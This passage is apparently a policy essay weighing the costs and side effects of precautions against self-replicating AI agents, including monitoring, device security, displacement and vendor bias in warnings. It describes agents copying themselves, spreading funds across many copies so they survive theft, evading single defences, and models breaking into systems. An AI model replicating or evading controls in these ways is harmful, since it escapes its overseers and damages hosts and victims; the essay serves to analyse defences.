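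The usual protection is to require that estimated benefits exceed costs by a wide margin. If the government had required benefits of at least twice the cost, it would have bought none of these measures. At a 1% chance of a $20 billion outbreak, the monitoring would also fail that requirement, because it costs $50 million and prevents an expected $60 million in damage. An $80,000 rehearsal that reduces the damage by 0.1% would pass, because it prevents an expected $200,000 in damage.

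One defence can also protect against several of the thousand threats. Well-secured devices resist ordinary botnets, and Michael Bailey, who researches computer worms at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that they would give rogue agents trouble too. Only part of the cost of securing them should therefore be counted as spending on protection against replicating agents.

### Risks that a precaution creates

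In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguished the *target risk*, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the *countervailing risks* it creates. A countervailing risk may be similar to the target risk or quite different, and it may affect other people. A measure can look successful to people who count only the target risk.

*False security* is hard to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose the monitoring in the invented example removes 30% of the loss from any outbreak, but companies feel safer and neglect other protections, which raises the yearly probability of an outbreak from 1% to 1.3%. The expected loss then falls from $200 million to $182 million instead of $140 million, so the monitoring costs $50 million and averts only $18 million. If the probability rose above 1.43%, the monitoring would increase the expected loss.

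*Surveillance* is another drawback. An inference provider that looks for replicating agents has to examine what customers send to its models, which may include medical notes or company secrets. A hosting provider that verifies identities has to store identity records, which thieves may steal. The people who lose privacy may not be the people the measure protects.

Precautions can also shut out honest newcomers. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, whose project provides identities for AI agents, suggested checking the age of an agent's payment address. The commenter wrote that someone can create 99 cryptocurrency addresses in 30 seconds but can't fake two years of existence. Checking age makes throwaway addresses easier to spot, but an honest business that opened last week would also have a new address, so a provider that relied on age would favour established companies.

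Some precautions have side effects for the victims of an outbreak. According to Engadget, Anthropic suggests that internet providers tell customers about an infection and then restrict them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against Mirai. A restricted household might be unable to work or reach its doctor online until someone cleans the device. This seems acceptable for a day or two if the device is infected, but a provider that wrongly restricted many households would do considerable harm.

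*Displacement* is the hardest effect to measure. If half of the agents that monitoring would have stopped move to unmonitored providers and do the same damage there, r falls from 30% to 15%. If monitoring also costs innocent businesses $20 million a year, its full cost rises to $70 million. Together, these changes raise the break-even probability from 0.83% to 2.3%.

Displacement could also make later control harder. In a reply to a reader, eggsyntax argued that a few inference providers would have great power over the first scaffold replicators, because open-weight models were too weak at long tasks. Blocking those agents would give their makers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw. By October 2026 these models had improved enough to make switching a serious concern. But many makers would switch anyway as the models improved, so leaving the agents alone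 would only preserve the providers' power for a while.

### Would partial suppression breed hardier agents?

The commenter who compared suppression to antibiotic resistance concluded that people shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will eliminate every replicator in its niche. The commenter's reasoning is that an agent can easily copy itself. An agent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether could give it all to one copy, which could then afford about 500 million tokens of inference, or split it among 100 copies, which could afford 5 million tokens each. A thief who emptied one of the 100 wallets would leave the other 99 copies running. The commenter therefore expects replicators to fill any niche that can support them, and thinks killing the weak ones would make room for the survivors.

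This is a real danger, but it depends heavily on the size of the population. If one agent in 10,000 (an invented figure) happens to be able to evade a particular measure, the chance that a population of 10 includes such an agent is about 0.1%. With 1,000 agents the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain that at least one can evade the measure. This fits the view of eggsyntax, who partly agreed and was less worried about a handful of replicators that hardly mutate. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore a good reason to act early.

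It is a weaker reason to do nothing later. If two measures work in unrelated ways, and one agent in 10,000 can evade each, only one in 100 million can evade both. The chance that a population of 100,000 contains such an agent is again about 0.1%. Defenders may therefore do better to save a weak measure until they can combine it with another. But even a measure that leaves survivors can be worthwhile if it prevents enough damage while it works. For example, patches helped reduce the Mirai botnet from 600,000 devices to about 100,000.

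Unlike a drug that kills most of an existing infection, secure passwords reduce the number of machines available to a replicator. They can still favour agents that break in by other means, but those agents have fewer machines to run on.

### Early outbreaks as warnings

The commenter who favoured weak defences at the outset hoped for a useful public alarm. The commenter who raised antibiotic resistance argued that clumsy replicators would also help by using up easy sources of stolen money that a more capable successor could have used to grow. This commenter argued that the longer such sources go unexploited, the further the first successful replicator will spread among people with no experience of fighting one.

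The argument is worth answering because people do often neglect a danger until it hurts someone. The obvious answer is that deliberate neglect would discredit the warning, though the first commenter doubted that the public was so rational. The commenter added that defences that failed through ordinary incompetence would also be informative, because they would suggest that people would handle more capable AI just as badly. But the commenter conceded that deliberate neglect could backfire, and that even a half-decent defence might produce a better result.

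The concession removes most of the case against cheap precautions. If a serious attempt at prevention fails, the resulting outbreak still warns the public. If it succeeds, records of the agents' failed attempts can show what they tried to do, without an outbreak.

People might also draw the wrong lesson from a clumsy outbreak. Another reader expected early replicators to make mistakes no human would make, and predicted that jokes about them would reassure people who didn't want to believe in the risk. Leaving defences weak would then cause damage without producing the intended alarm.

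The plan is worthwhile only if the warning prevents more loss than the early outbreak causes. Suppose a clumsy outbreak costs $1 billion and the expected loss from later, more capable agents is $5 billion. The warning would have to reduce that later loss by more than 20% on average, including the cases in which people ignore it. This reduction would have to be in addition to any that comes from what people have already learned from the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic. eggsyntax counted warnings among the few upsides of such outbreaks but thought the case for direct harm was clearer.

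### Who gains from the alarm?

Ciaran Martin raised a different doubt when he accused Anthropic of vendor exaggeration over its experiments with household devices, Geo News reported. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was harsher, writing that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed, according to The Dispute Index.

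Anthropic had faced similar criticism in November 2025, after it reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to automate attacks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts said that the company had probably understated how much of the work humans did. Rachyl Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that alarming disclosures had strengthened the company's reputation for openness. Anthropic filed to go public soon after it published the device experiments.

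The motive is less clear than this suggests. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that AI companies are more likely to be worried about reckless competitors. Alarm can also put off customers and investors. Kommersant's Russian news report *Anthropic нагоняет страху* says Anthropic warned investors that AI risks, including break-ins by its own models, could directly reduce its revenue. That warning isn't strong evidence of sincerity, because companies that sell shares have to disclose such risks.

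Martin's charge most weakens claims that depend on Anthropic's judgement, such as its forecast that small replicators may be only months away. It does much less to weaken the wider evidence that agents can copy themselves. University researchers ran the 33-machine worm experiment. In the RepliBench paper, which came from a government institute, Black and colleagues cautioned that even success on every component task would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. Palisade is an AI-safety organisation, so it has its own reasons to look for alarming results. But Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who had dismissed its system as a worm with a planner attached, told Live Science that the rapid rise in success rates was new.

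A biased warning is still weak evidence of a danger, so someone who discounts it should stay close to their original estimate of the risk rather than drop to zero. To use invented figures, suppose someone puts the chance of an outbreak next year at 1%, then hears a company's warning. If the company would issue it 90% of the time when an outbreak was coming and 10% of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 8%. If the company exaggerates so often that it would issue the warning 60% of the time even when no outbreak was coming, the estimate should rise only to about 1.5%.

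Anthropic's commercial motive matters more when a government is choosing measures. The company wouldn't obviously profit from better passwords on cameras or from internet providers that isolate infected homes, but it might profit from limits on open-weight models, which compete with its own. A government should therefore want independent evidence before adopting such limits, even if it accepts the company's account of the danger.

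### When "cheap, so do it" is sound

A low price is a good reason to act without settling every dispute about probability when a measure meets these conditions:

- It is worth its cost even if an outbreak would be no worse than past ones.
- Its expected benefit is well above its full cost, including false alarms, lost privacy and whatever harm it moves elsewhere.
- No other use of the same money and staff would clearly do more good.
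- It doesn't merely remove the weakest agents from a large, changing population.
- Someone checks whether it works, and can stop it if it doesn't.

The first two conditions alone are demanding. Suppose the yearly probability of an outbreak is 1%, L is capped at NotPetya's $10 billion, and the benefit must be at least twice the cost. An $80,000 rehearsal passes if it removes 0.16% of the expected loss, but the hypothetical $50 million monitoring service would have to remove all of it. If the service removes 30%, as assumed, it passes only if the yearly probability is at least 3.3%. Its supporters therefore can't rely on its low price and have to argue for a higher probability, a larger loss or a lower required ratio of benefit to cost.
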